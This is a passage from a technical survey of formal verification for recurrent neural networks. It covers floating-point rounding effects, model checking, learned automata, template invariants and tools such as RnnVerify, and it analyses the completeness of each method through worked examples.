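With halves rounded up, the first step can reach 1/4 and 1/2, and the second can reach 3/4. An input of 1 then gives an average of 7/8, which rounds to 1, so the property "h stays below 1" fails at step 3. With halves rounded down, 7/8 becomes 3/4. The search ends after 20 transitions, having reached only the states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the property holds at every length.

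Ordinary floating-point arithmetic behaves the same way, but at a later step. Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits, so the numbers just below 1 are 2^(−53) apart and those between 1 and 2 are 2^(−52) apart. If every input is 1, the computed state equals the exact value 1 − 2^(−t) up to step 53. At step 54 the sum h + x is 2 − 2^(−53), halfway between the neighbouring doubles 2 − 2^(−52) and 2. Under the default IEEE 754 rule, ties to even, the sum rounds to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is 2. Halving this gives a state of 1, so the property fails. No other inputs can reach 1 sooner, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the sequence of ones still gives the highest state at each length.

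| Arithmetic | Does h always stay below 1? |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | Yes |
| Grid of quarters, halves rounded up | No, fails at step 3 |
| Grid of quarters, rounded down | Yes |
| Single precision, ties to even | No, fails at step 25 |
| Double precision, ties to even | No, fails at step 54 |
| Double precision, rounded towards zero | Yes |

Every row uses the same weights, and each verdict is correct for the arithmetic used in that row. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove the property for all lengths, but running the program on a conventional computer for 54 steps would refute it.

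### What the argument needs to fix

Rounding is one of several choices that can change the verdict, and the order of operations is another. Suppose the grid is still quarters with ties rounded up, but inputs go only up to 3/4. If the program adds h and x before halving, an input of 3/4 at every step takes the state to 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, and it never reaches 1. If the program halves each number first and rounds the results, 3/4 becomes 3/8 and then 1/2, so the same inputs take the state to 1/2, 3/4 and then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

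Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, does not prescribe the order of arithmetic operations. They translated benchmark networks from ONNX into C and re-ran the counterexamples that real-valued verifiers had found. For 2 of 208 violated properties, no counterexample worked in the C program.

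The set of allowed inputs also needs an exact definition, because adding a single value can change the verdict. Over the real numbers, the averaging unit stays below 1 whether or not the input may equal 1. In double precision with ties to even, it reaches 1 if inputs may equal 1. If inputs must be below 1, the largest is 1 − 2^(−53), and the average of two numbers no larger than this never rounds above it, so the unit stays below 1.

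The number of bits must be enough for intermediate results as well as stored ones. On the grid of quarters, the sum h + x can be as large as 2, which is outside the grid's range, so the example assumes a wider register for the sum. A strict definition, as in the work on graph neural networks, requires all parameters and internal computations to use the fixed-width format. The number of units must include everything the network carries forward, such as an LSTM's separate cell state.

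Overflow needs a rule too, as the "until" unit shows, and so do functions such as tanh, because the C standard leaves their exact results to each library. The activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues give two 32-bit inputs near 15 for which the larger input has the smaller output. The averaging unit was easy to analyse because a larger input gives a larger next state, which would not always hold for a unit that used SoftSign.

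Once all these choices are fixed, the undecidability proof no longer applies, because its stack encoding needs numbers with unlimited digits. In double precision, the encoding is exact for every stack of up to 26 bits, but rounding corrupts some 27-bit stacks.

### What model checkers have handled

The bound 2^(bd) grows quickly. A network of 20 one-bit units has 1,048,576 states, which a laptop can list in moments. A network of 16 eight-bit units has 2^128 states, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion states per second, a search that reached them all would take about 10^22 years. Even a single double-precision unit restricted to [0, 1] has about 4.6 × 10^18 possible values.

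Symbolic model checkers are designed to avoid listing states one by one. A common tool is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit after another and stores identical parts only once. It can represent a very large set of states compactly if the set has a regular structure. The model checker starts from the set {h(0)} and repeatedly adds all states one step away, using a single operation on the diagram each time, until the set stops growing. This gives the same result as the exhaustive search, but the diagram can become too large for memory.

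*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds binary decision diagrams (BDDs) for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are single bits. It translates each block of the network into conditions on how many bits in a group are 1, then encodes these conditions as BDDs. The resulting diagrams relate the network's inputs to its outputs and are used to count inputs, for example those on which the network is robust. A similar diagram for one update of a binarised recurrent network would supply the "one step away" operation that the model checker needs.

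Figures for networks that carry a state come mostly from spiking neural networks, in which a neuron accumulates a potential over time, fires when the potential is high enough and then resets. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, update the potential with the rule

p(t+1) = max(0, r·p(t) + weighted sum of incoming spikes),

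where r is a leak factor between 0 and 1. The potential takes finitely many values and firing is random, so the network is a finite Markov chain. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then computes the probability that the network satisfies a property. The table gives the number of states that the networks can reach.

| Network | With a recovery period after each spike | Without a recovery period | Weights rounded to whole numbers from −3 to 3 |
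|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Chain of 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| Chain of 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| Chain of 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |
| Diamond of 5 | Out of memory at 2 GB | 1,511 | 98 |

Each neuron carries its own state forward, but the connections between neurons form no loops, and Zandian Jazi and colleagues list recurrent connections as future work. Their paper gives no running times.

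The network reaches only a small fraction of its possible states. Without a recovery period, each neuron in the four-neuron chain has 242 possible local states, which gives about 3.4 billion combinations, and the network reaches 6,917 of them. The paper's formula, which counts all combinations, predicts that rounding the weights should shrink the chain's state space by a factor of about 89,500. The number of reachable states shrinks by a factor of about 79.

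Rounding the weights also changes the network. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron with threshold 80 receives a spike of weight 80 and should fire. After rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so one such spike is no longer enough. In another, two spikes of weight 50 stay below a threshold of 120, but after rounding they reach it. The paper proves that such disagreements occur only near the threshold, but a verdict on the rounded network may still be wrong for the original.

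The much earlier *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning* (2018) did include a loop. It uses model checking on four neurons that inhibit one another, so that one silences the rest. It reports weights for which the network has settled by time 70 on every path.

Software verifiers work on the network's code instead. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) treats the code as a finite transition system in which each instruction is a step. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small problems with 32-bit floating-point code, giving each 15 minutes and 15 GB of memory per problem. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

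Eighty of these problems concern recurrent Hopfield networks, which restore damaged patterns of signs. The networks have 4 to 64 units and run for one to four steps, so a perfect score would establish completeness only for a few steps. The smallest has 4 × 32 = 128 bits of state, as many as 16 eight-bit units. The reference verdicts rely on the argument that the outputs always rise with the inputs. That argument fails in 32-bit arithmetic for the half of the networks that use SoftSign, so their verdicts are secure only if the output limits leave room for rounding.

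Published sizes and running times for unbounded model checking of quantised or binarised recurrent networks are hard to find. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) left quantised and binarised networks to future work, and its newer version has no category for them either.

### Checking an automaton learned from the network

Another way to get a finite-state system is to learn an automaton from the network's behaviour and check the automaton. This works for large networks and needs no access to their weights, but the resulting proof applies to the automaton and may not hold for the network.

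Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider networks that accept or reject words over a finite alphabet. The property is an automaton A that accepts every word that the network is allowed to accept. They use L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton by asking whether the network accepts particular words and whether a proposed automaton accepts the same words as the network. Their method repeats the following steps:

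1. L* proposes an automaton H.
2. A graph search looks for a word that H accepts and A rejects.
3. If there is such a word, the program runs it on the network. If the network accepts it, the program reports a violation. Otherwise L* uses the word to correct H.
4. If there is no such word, the program samples random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word to correct H. If the sample contains none, the program reports that the property holds.

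A "violated" verdict is always right, because the network itself has accepted the word. A loop in H can also suggest a family of violations, obtained by repeating the part of the word that goes round the loop. A "holds" verdict depends on the sample in step 4, because the graph search proves that H satisfies the property, but only random testing checks that H agrees with the network.

Such a test can support the claim, with confidence 1 − γ, that violations make up less than a share ε of random words. If their share is ε or more, n samples contain none with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so about ln(1/γ)/ε samples are enough, which is about 3,000 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05. For the simpler method of testing the network directly on random words, Khmelnitsky and colleagues give log(2/ε)/(2γ²) samples, where ε and γ appear to be swapped. For the same values, this formula gives about 1,520 samples,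 which would miss violations with a share of ε about 22 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

Random testing can miss errors on rare words even when the sample size is correct. Suppose the averaging unit reads only the letters 0 and 1, runs in double precision, and accepts a word if its final state is 1. After a 0 the state is at most 1/2, so an accepted word must end in at least 53 ones. If both letters are equally likely, a random word ends this way with probability at most 2^(−53). The test would almost certainly find no counterexample, and L* would keep an automaton that rejects every word, although the network accepts a word of 54 ones.

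Other learning methods leave a similar gap. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav compare the proposed automaton with a simplified, discrete version of the network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that they do this because comparing the automaton with the network itself is generally intractable. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that agreement between these two approximations does not prove that either matches the network. L* may also run forever if no finite automaton matches the network, so some versions limit the number of states and the length of the words.

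*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) trained 3,600 networks on formal languages and found automaton extraction with L* markedly unstable. Methods that divide the hidden states into discrete groups did consistently better, even on partly trained networks. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend learning to vectors of floating-point numbers, which earlier automata with finite alphabets could not handle. Their method learns from a finite set of recorded runs, which cannot rule out different behaviour on longer sequences.

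A learned automaton can also be exact. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) makes each hidden vector a state and merges two states if the network sends both to the same vector for every possible input. The automaton behaves the same as the network if the program compares vectors bit for bit and follows every input from every state until no new state appears. This procedure is the exhaustive search with a merging step added. If the program treats nearly equal vectors as equal, small differences can add up over a long sequence.

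One way to close the gap is to run the finite machine in place of the network. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) inserts a small module that restricts a trained network's memory to a limited set of codes. The method then extracts a finite machine from this "near equivalent" network and removes redundant states. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of module for agents that see only part of their environment, and turns the network into a controller with at most 3^B memory states, where B is the number of units in the module. A proof about the controller applies to the deployed system if the controller makes the decisions, even if it differs from the original network.

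If the original network stays in use, the verifier has to prove that H accepts every word that the network accepts. For a fixed-precision network, the exhaustive search can do this by running the network and H side by side and looking for a word that the network accepts and H rejects. If H has m states, the search may have to visit m·2^(bd) pairs of states, so the proof can take more computation than checking the property on the network directly. It can still save computation when there are many properties to check, because the verifier compares the network with H only once and can then check each property on the smaller machine.

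## Complete relative to a chosen form of invariant

Exhaustive search can settle fixed-precision networks because they have finitely many states. With exact arithmetic, a network may reach infinitely many states, and a proof for every length then needs an inductive invariant. Most verifiers look for one only among sets of a prescribed form, called a template. For example, the interval template for a single hidden unit consists of all sets 0 ≤ h ≤ c, and the verifier has to find a value of c that gives a proof.

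A sound verifier is template-complete, for a given template and class of networks, if it returns "holds" after finitely many steps whenever some choice of the template's unknown numbers gives an inductive invariant without forbidden outputs. If a property is true but no set of the template's form proves it, a template-complete verifier may return "unknown" or run forever.

Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, separates the completeness of a family of invariants from the completeness of the search within it. In one of his examples, a program counts up from 0 and resets its counter after 42. The interval [0, 42] proves that the counter never reaches 1,000. A standard method computes the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, then extrapolates to [0, ∞) so that it can finish. Because of this extrapolation, called widening,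 the method misses the proof even though [0, 42] belongs to the family. If the counter may start anywhere from 0 to 42, the same method finds the proof, although the program now has more possible behaviours.

Claims about invariants can concern any of four questions:

- Does this particular set prove the property?
- Does some choice of numbers in a fixed template prove it?
- Does any member of an unlimited family, such as all polyhedra, prove it?
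- Does the family contain a proof of every true property?

### Checking one candidate

If the network has ReLU units and rational weights, and the candidate set I is described by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", then it is decidable whether I proves the property. The verifier checks that h(0) is in I, that no state in I gives a forbidden output, and that no allowed input leads from a state in I to a state outside it. The last check involves a single copy of the network, so a complete verifier for feed-forward networks can carry it out, and the amount of computation does not depend on the length of the sequences.

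If the verifier finds a step that leaves I, the candidate I is not inductive, but the property may still hold, because the network may never reach the state where that step begins. For example, suppose two units follow a(t) = b(t−1) and b(t) = b(t−1), both starting at 0. Then a is always 0, so the property "a never exceeds 1" holds. But the set of all states with a ≤ 1 is not inductive, because (0, 5) leads to (5, 5). Adding the condition b ≤ 1 makes it inductive.

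For tanh or sigmoid units, the check involves the exponential function, and nobody knows whether it is decidable in general.

### Filling in a fixed template

Write I(p) for the set that the template gives when p is the list of unknown numbers. The template contains a proof exactly when this statement is true:

there is a p such that h(0) is in I(p), no state in I(p) gives a forbidden output, and every allowed step from I(p) ends in I(p).

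For ReLU networks and templates built from polynomial inequalities, Tarski's procedure decides this statement by quantifier elimination, which replaces conditions on every state and input with conditions on p alone. For example, if a unit halves its state and adds an input between 0 and 1, the largest next state from the interval [0, c] is c/2 + 1. The interval is therefore inductive exactly when c/2 + 1 ≤ c, which simplifies to c ≥ 2, a condition that contains neither the state nor the input. If the output must stay below 3, any c with 2 ≤ c < 3 gives a proof.

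Some templates, such as the interval template, fix the directions of their inequalities and leave only the limits unknown, so the conditions on the invariant are linear. Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, reports that for programs with real variables and linear arithmetic, deciding whether a suitable invariant of this kind exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the limits, but checking the guess is as hard as verifying a feed-forward network.

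The problem is still decidable when the directions are also unknown, as long as the number of inequalities is bounded. The conditions then multiply unknown coefficients by unknown states, which Tarski's procedure allows. But this procedure is far too slow for large networks, and Monniaux recommends other exact methods in practice, such as policy iteration, which solves a series of simpler equation systems.

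### Allowing any polyhedron

A convex polyhedron is the set of solutions of finitely many linear inequalities. If a verifier may use any number of inequalities, it can still be template-complete by listing all polyhedra with rational coefficients and checking each one. It stops if one of them proves the property, so whether such a polyhedron exists is semi-decidable.

In general, no algorithm can decide whether a suitable polyhedral invariant exists. Monniaux proved this in 2017 for programs with linear updates that may also test a quadratic condition. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proves that it also holds when all the tests are linear, which had been an open question.

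His proof turns a counter machine into a program with a clock t and a number y that equals t(t+1)/2. After each step of the machine, the pair (t, y) lies on a parabola, at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and so on. If the machine runs forever, any polyhedron that contains all these points also contains points below the parabola, because its boundary has finitely many flat pieces and the parabola eventually rises faster than any straight line. If the machine halts, there are only finitely many points, and every weighted average of them lies on or above the parabola.

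The program has to treat points below the parabola as errors and ignore those above it. The 2017 proof compared y with the quadratic formula. The 2026 proof copies t and y and runs the copy backwards, from (t, y) to (t − 1, y − t), which requires only linear arithmetic:

- The genuine point (3, 6) goes to (2, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the machine takes its next step.
- The point (2, 2), below the parabola, goes to (1, 0) and then (0, −1). The negative number sends the program to its forbidden state.
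- The point (2, 3.5), halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 6), goes to (1, 1.5) and then (0, 0.5), where no rule applies and the program stops.

Monniaux shows that a suitable polyhedron exists exactly when the machine halts. The construction needs only six numerical variables.

The theorem does not settle the question for ReLU networks. In Monniaux's programs, a state that satisfies no test has no next state, and the proof uses this to exclude the mixed points. A ReLU network gives every state a next state and maps nearby states to nearby states, so it cannot stop at those points.

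For finite unions of polyhedra, the question is undecidable for ReLU networks as well. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a network has an invariant of this form that proves a given property. Write a program P that obtains its own code, builds the network that simulates P, and runs D on the property "P never halts with output 1". If D answers "yes", P halts with output 1, and if D answers "no", P halts with output 0. Either way D is wrong:

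- If P halts with output 1, the property is false, so no invariant proves it, although D answered "yes".
- If P halts with output 0, the network passes through finitely many states and then stays in one of them. These points form an invariant that proves the property, with one polyhedron per point, although D answered "no".

The argument fails for a single polyhedron, because a polyhedron that contains the points also contains their weighted averages, which may lead to forbidden outputs. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019) contains a related proof for programs that repeatedly choose between two linear updates without any tests. The proof needs at least two updates to choose from.

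### A proof for every true property

A family of invariants that contained every network's set of reachable states would be enough for all proofs. But by the parallel-search argument, no program can list and check the members of a family that is enough for all proofs. A program can do this with finite unions of polyhedra for ReLU networks with rational weights, so those unions are not enough for such networks.

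Richer families do contain every reachable set. For programs that compute with whole numbers, Monniaux describes a family of formulas that begin "there are whole numbers such that" and continue with ordinary arithmetic. Such a formula can state that some number of steps leads to a given state, because whole numbers can encode an entire run. The family therefore contains a suitable invariant for every true property, but no algorithm can check, for every formula in the family, whether it is inductive.

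Stephen Cook drew a related distinction in 1978 for a system of rules for proving programs correct. No such system can prove every true claim about programs, because it would then have to prove every true statement about whole numbers, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Cook proved that the rules are complete relative to the assumptions that the user can consult all true statements in the language used for conditions on program states, and that this language can express the conditions a proof needs, including loop invariants.

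Relative completeness in Cook's sense therefore assumes an oracle that no algorithm can implement. Template-completeness needs no oracle, but it covers only properties that can be proved with an invariant of the template's form.

### The averaging unit under different templates

The averaging unit, h(t) = (h(t−1) + x(t))/2, stays below 1 for inputs from 0 to 1, but no interval of the form [0, c] can prove this. The largest next state from such an interval is (c + 1)/2, which is at most c only if c ≥ 1. The interval must also exclude 1, which requires c < 1. The interval [0, 1] is inductive but too weak, because it contains the forbidden state 1.

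No other closed set works either, because any invariant contains the reachable states 1 − 2^(−t), and a closed set that contains them also contains their limit, 1. This rules out every polyhedron defined by ≤ inequalities and every finite union of such polyhedra.

With the template 0 ≤ h < c, the next state is always below (c + 1)/2, so the set is inductive when c ≥ 1. It excludes the forbidden states when c ≤ 1. Only c = 1 therefore gives a proof. A verifier needs exact arithmetic to use it, because a solver that tolerates errors of one millionth cannot distinguish 1 from a number just below it.

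A template can also let the bound depend on time, as in h(t) ≤ α·t. The step from t to t + 1 requires (αt + 1)/2 ≤ α(t + 1), or α(t + 2) ≥ 1. The strictest case is t = 0, which gives α ≥ 1/2. With α = 1/2, the state is at most 1/2 after one step and therefore at most 3/4 after two, so the property holds up to length 2. But the template's bound at t = 2 is 1, and a state of 1 with an input of 1 gives 1 again, so the proof fails at length 3.

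| Form of the invariant | Best member | Lengths for which it proves "h stays below 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ h ≤ c | c = 1 | none |
| 0 ≤ h < c | c = 1 | all |
| Finite union of closed polyhedra | every invariant contains 1 | none |
| h(t) ≤ α·t | α = 1/2 | 1 and 2 |
| h(t) ≤ 1 − r^t | r = 1/2 | all |

Whether closed intervals fail depends on the exact limit. If the state only had to stay below 1.01, the interval [0, 1] would prove it, and if the inputs only went up to 0.99, [0, 0.99] would prove the original property.

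### RnnVerify

RnnVerify, the tool by Jacoby and colleagues, uses a template that is linear in time. For each hidden unit it looks for slopes α_l and α_u such that

α_l·t ≤ h(t) ≤ α_u·t.

It makes the previous state and the time t extra inputs of a feed-forward network that is almost the same size as one copy of the recurrent network. One query checks that the bounds are inductive. Another checks whether any state within the bounds can lead to a forbidden output at some step up to a chosen horizon.

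Since the bounds usually widen with t, the method is mainly useful for proofs up to a fixed horizon. Its running time depends much less on the horizon than it would if the network were unrolled. On one small network, RnnVerify settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

For a single hidden unit, RnnVerify finds the upper slope α by binary search. If a slope is not inductive, it tries a larger one, and if a slope is inductive but too weak to prove the property, it tries a smaller one. For example, suppose the toy network h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + x(t)) has inputs from −3 to 3 and the property is "the output stays below 16 for five steps". A slope is inductive if it is at least 3. The state before the fifth step is then at most 4α, so the output is at most 4α + 3, and the proof works when 3 ≤ α < 3.25. Starting from the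 range −1,000 to 1,000, the search succeeds with its thirteenth candidate, about 3.17.

If the property is instead "the output never exceeds 15", only α = 3 proves it, and the binary search never tries exactly 3 from that starting range. It stops once the remaining range is narrower than a preset width and returns "False", although the template contains a proof. The binary search is therefore template-complete only if the slopes that prove the property fill an interval wider than that width.

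Layers with several units are harder because their bounds depend on each other. Consider

a(t) = max(0, a(t−1) + b(t−1) − x(t))

b(t) = max(0, b(t−1) − a(t−1) + x(t))

with both units starting at 0, inputs from −3 to 3 and a horizon of 3. Let A and B be the upper slopes, with lower slopes of 0. The bound on b requires B ≥ 3, and the bound on a requires A ≥ 3 + 2B, so the smallest slopes are B = 3 and A = 9. A search that adjusted one slope at a time could choose A first and then have to revise it after raising B.

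RnnVerify uses mixed-integer linear programming to find all the slopes of a layer together. Jacoby and colleagues write that the solver is guaranteed to return a valid invariant or correctly report that none exists. This guarantee holds in exact arithmetic for a single layer whose inputs have fixed ranges. A unit's next value is largest when each previous state with a positive weight is at its upper bound and each with a negative weight is at its lower bound, so the condition on all states becomes a few inequalities in the slopes.

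According to Jacoby and colleagues, the method's main disadvantage is that these inequalities must cover every step up to the horizon. For such a layer, the first and last steps would be enough, because both sides of each inequality are linear in t.

The solver can also find the best slopes directly. If two choices of slopes are both inductive, so is the choice that takes the tighter of the two bounds for each unit. A tightest choice therefore exists, and the solver finds it by minimising the total width of the bounds. If these slopes are not enough to prove the property, no others are.

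The guarantee does not extend to whole networks if the search describes each layer's inputs only by their ranges. In the earlier example, the unit z always stays at 0, although interval arithmetic lets it rise by 1 at every step. An exact check would accept a slope of 0 for z, but a search that uses only the ranges would propose a slope of 1.

Sometimes the template itself makes the bound loose or rules out an inductive bound. Let h(t) = max(0, 1.1·h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0 and inputs from 0 to 1, and consider the bound h(t) ≤ αt. The smallest α that makes this bound inductive for the first 10 steps is 10, which bounds h(10) by 100, while the true maximum is about 15.9. No α makes it inductive for 11 steps.

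Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks. They asked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker overtake the top one at the last step, using 25 voice inputs held constant over time and every horizon from 2 to 20. RnnVerify proved robustness for 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67 per cent) and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25 at four horizons.

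| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tool proved fewer queries as layers got wider and sequences got longer. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to bounds that loosen as t grows, while the units' actual values usually change little. In a few cases the tool proved fewer queries at one horizon than at the next, longer one, which they traced to numerical instability in the solvers. So even for one layer, the solver's guarantee may fail because of rounding errors.

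### Invariants for recurrent agents

Hosseini and Lomuscio study a recurrent network that acts in an environment. For unbounded properties, their method tries only one candidate invariant for the environment, the set C of all safe states. It assumes that the environment has stayed in C so far, computes the actions the network might take, and checks that none of them leads out of C.

This method is sound, but it cannot prove true properties whose safe set is not inductive by itself. The two-unit example shows this problem if its values describe the environment, because "a never exceeds 1" is true but proving it requires the extra condition b ≤ 1.

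Hosseini and Lomuscio say that their computed set contains exactly the actions the agent can take at any time step. No algorithm that always finishes can compute that set exactly for every ReLU network, because the set would show whether a network's halt unit ever reaches 1. A method that computes a larger set is still sound but may prove fewer properties. Their three-page abstract reports no experiments.

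The method succeeds on the averaging unit if the unit is treated as the environment. This works because the set of all states below 1 is inductive and the property language of the 2023 abstract allows strict inequalities, though the solver would still need to handle the strict inequality exactly.

Hosseini and colleagues use two tests to recognise a long enough horizon. Both are also searches for an invariant that repeat steps instead of using a template. The first is a search for the smallest invariant, which is the set of reachable states. The second is a search for the largest, done by moving the whole state space forward until only safe states remain.

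As explained earlier, neither search finishes on the averaging unit when its state space is the interval from 0 to 1. A larger state space does not help. For example, if the state space is the interval from 0 to 2, moving it forward t times gives the interval from 0 to 1 + 2^(−t), which always contains 1.

If the limit were 1.1, the largest-invariant search would find a proof after four steps, when the upper end is 1.0625. The smallest-invariant search would still run forever. If the limit were 0.9, both searches would find the violation at step 4, because both check the reachable states at every step.

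Another way to look for the largest invariant is to start from the safe states, remove those from which some input leads outside the set, and repeat. On the averaging unit, this method finishes at once because no state below 1 can step to 1. With a limit of 0.9, the first three rounds remove the states from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 upwards, respectively. The fourth removes the starting state 0, so the property fails at length 4. This method can also run forever on other networks, but the example shows that whether a search for the largest invariant succeeds can depend on where it starts.

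In the cart-pole task, Hosseini and colleagues asked whether the pole's angle stays within a limit forever, using four limits from π/40 to π/10, and also required the cart to stay near the centre. They allowed the searches up to nine steps:

- The network with one recurrent layer of 16 units violated all four limits, which the algorithm established in less than three seconds each.
- The network with two layers of 16 units met all four, with proofs that took at most 12 seconds.
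- The network with one layer of 32 units was much harder. The table marks a smallest invariant for the strictest limit, found in 41.3 seconds, but lists timeouts of 10,000 seconds for two looser limits. These entries do not fit together, because the smallest invariant does not depend on the limit and a proof for the strictest limit covers the looser ones.

### Growing a polytope until it is inductive

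In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) look for invariants that are polytopes, or bounded polyhedra. Their networks have seven hidden units and perform a version of a decision task in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. Each run takes 110 steps, including 50 in which the network receives the noisy motion signal and 50 in which it must answer.

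Their verifier computes the reachable states exactly, as a collection of polytopes, but the number of polytopes can explode. To avoid following a polytope P through all the remaining steps, the verifier tries to enlarge it into an invariant:

1. It computes the set of states that one step from P can reach. If this set lies inside P, then P is inductive.
2. Otherwise it moves the faces of P outwards, without turning them, until P contains the new states. It also cuts P down to the smallest box that contains both sets.
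3. It repeats both steps until P is inductive or no longer safe.

The method chooses the directions of the faces while it runs, but each face then keeps its direction, so the method searches a template with fixed directions. An exact procedure can decide whether some positions of the faces give a proof, but this iteration may never finish. For the averaging unit, starting from the state 0, it gives the intervals [0, 0.5], [0, 0.75], [0, 0.875] and so on, which are all safe but not inductive. Widening would make the iteration stop, but it would remove the upper limit and produce an unsafe set.

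If enlarging the polytope makes it unsafe, every invariant in the template that contains the original polytope is also unsafe, because each enlargement adds only what such an invariant must contain. This conclusion requires an exact safety check, but for the motion phase, Zhang and colleagues estimate safety in the answering phase with interval arithmetic, which can report a safe polytope as unsafe.

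One property required the network to answer correctly whenever the motion signal stays within a given range. With a limit of 100 minutes per range, the invariant method settled 27 of 30 ranges, compared with 23 for exact propagation without invariants. For a harder property, in which one strong signal points the wrong way, it settled 23 of 48 cases, while the exact mode of NNV, another verification tool, settled 29.

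### What "unknown" establishes

An inconclusive result can carry very different information, depending on the method that produced it.

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| An exact procedure finds no invariant in a fixed template | No set of that form proves the property, which may be true or false |
| A search through all polyhedra is still running | None of the candidates tried so far works |
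| RnnVerify is inconclusive | The search found no linear bounds that prove the property, although such bounds may exist |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio's method returns "False" for an unbounded property | The check on the safe set failed, but the property may still be true |
| Hosseini and colleagues' exact method returns "Unknown" after k steps | The property holds up to step k, but neither search proved it for all lengths |
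| Zhang and colleagues' polytope becomes unsafe | The attempt to build an invariant failed, so the verifier continues with exact propagation |

When Hosseini and colleagues' method uses bound propagation instead of an exact solver, it can return "Unknown" even if the property fails within k steps, because bound propagation cannot distinguish a real violation from a false alarm.

A user who knows that a template contains no proof can try a richer one, such as strict inequalities for the averaging unit. RnnVerify's 931 inconclusive queries are harder to act on, because the cause could be a weak search, a weak template or a network that is not robust. Each of those queries covers at most 20 steps, so an exact fixed-length verifier could in principle resolve it.

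## Complete except in borderline cases

The averaging unit is awkward to verify mainly because its limit is exactly 1. The property holds with a limit of 1.1 and fails with a limit of 0.9, and changing either limit slightly doesn't change the answer. An instance is robust if no sufficiently small perturbation changes its answer, and borderline if arbitrarily small perturbations can change it.

*Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) defines a quasi-decision procedure as an algorithm that never gives a wrong answer and finishes on every robust instance. On a borderline instance it may run forever. For example, "some x between −1 and 1 has sin x = 0" is robust, because the sine curve crosses 0 and a slight shift only moves the crossing. "Some x between 1 and 2 has sin x = 1" is true but borderline, because the sine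 curve only touches 1, and changing the equation to sin x = 1.0001 makes the claim false.

Whether an instance is borderline also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Franek and colleagues note that "x − 1 = 0" has a robust solution, but "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0" does not, because a perturbation may change the two copies differently.

### Noise at every step

The idea comes from the study of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, as a thermostat does. Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, perturbs the system with noise and gives a method for proving safety that can fail only if safety depends on the absence of noise. Ratschan (2014), in *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable*, perturbs the problem instance and proves that his algorithm finishes whenever the property still holds after a small change. Damm, Pinto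 and Ratschan (2005) had already proved termination for robust non-linear hybrid systems, and argue that safety-critical control applications are robust.

The version closest to recurrent networks is by Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*. One of their models is the piecewise affine map, which applies a linear rule plus a constant in each region of a bounded state space. A ReLU network with a fixed input is such a map. Their noise can move the state by any distance less than ε after every step. To prove that the map never reaches a target state, one can proceed as follows:

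1. Divide the state space into boxes of width δ.
2. Draw an arrow from one box to another if the map takes some point of the first box to within δ of the second.
3. Look for a path from the box of the starting state to the box of the target.
4. If there is none, the target is unreachable, even with noise smaller than δ. Otherwise halve δ and start again.

Each arrow corresponds to a step with noise of at most C·δ, where C depends on how much the map stretches distances. So if a path exists at every δ, the target is reachable with arbitrarily small noise. Running the exact map alongside this search gives a quasi-decision procedure, because the run confirms any target that the map reaches without noise.

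Suppose the averaging unit always receives the input 1 and its state space is the interval from 0 to 2. With δ = 0.1, no path leads to a box that extends above 1.4, so the state never equals 1.5. If the target is 1, some path leads to a box containing it at every δ, so the search never finishes.

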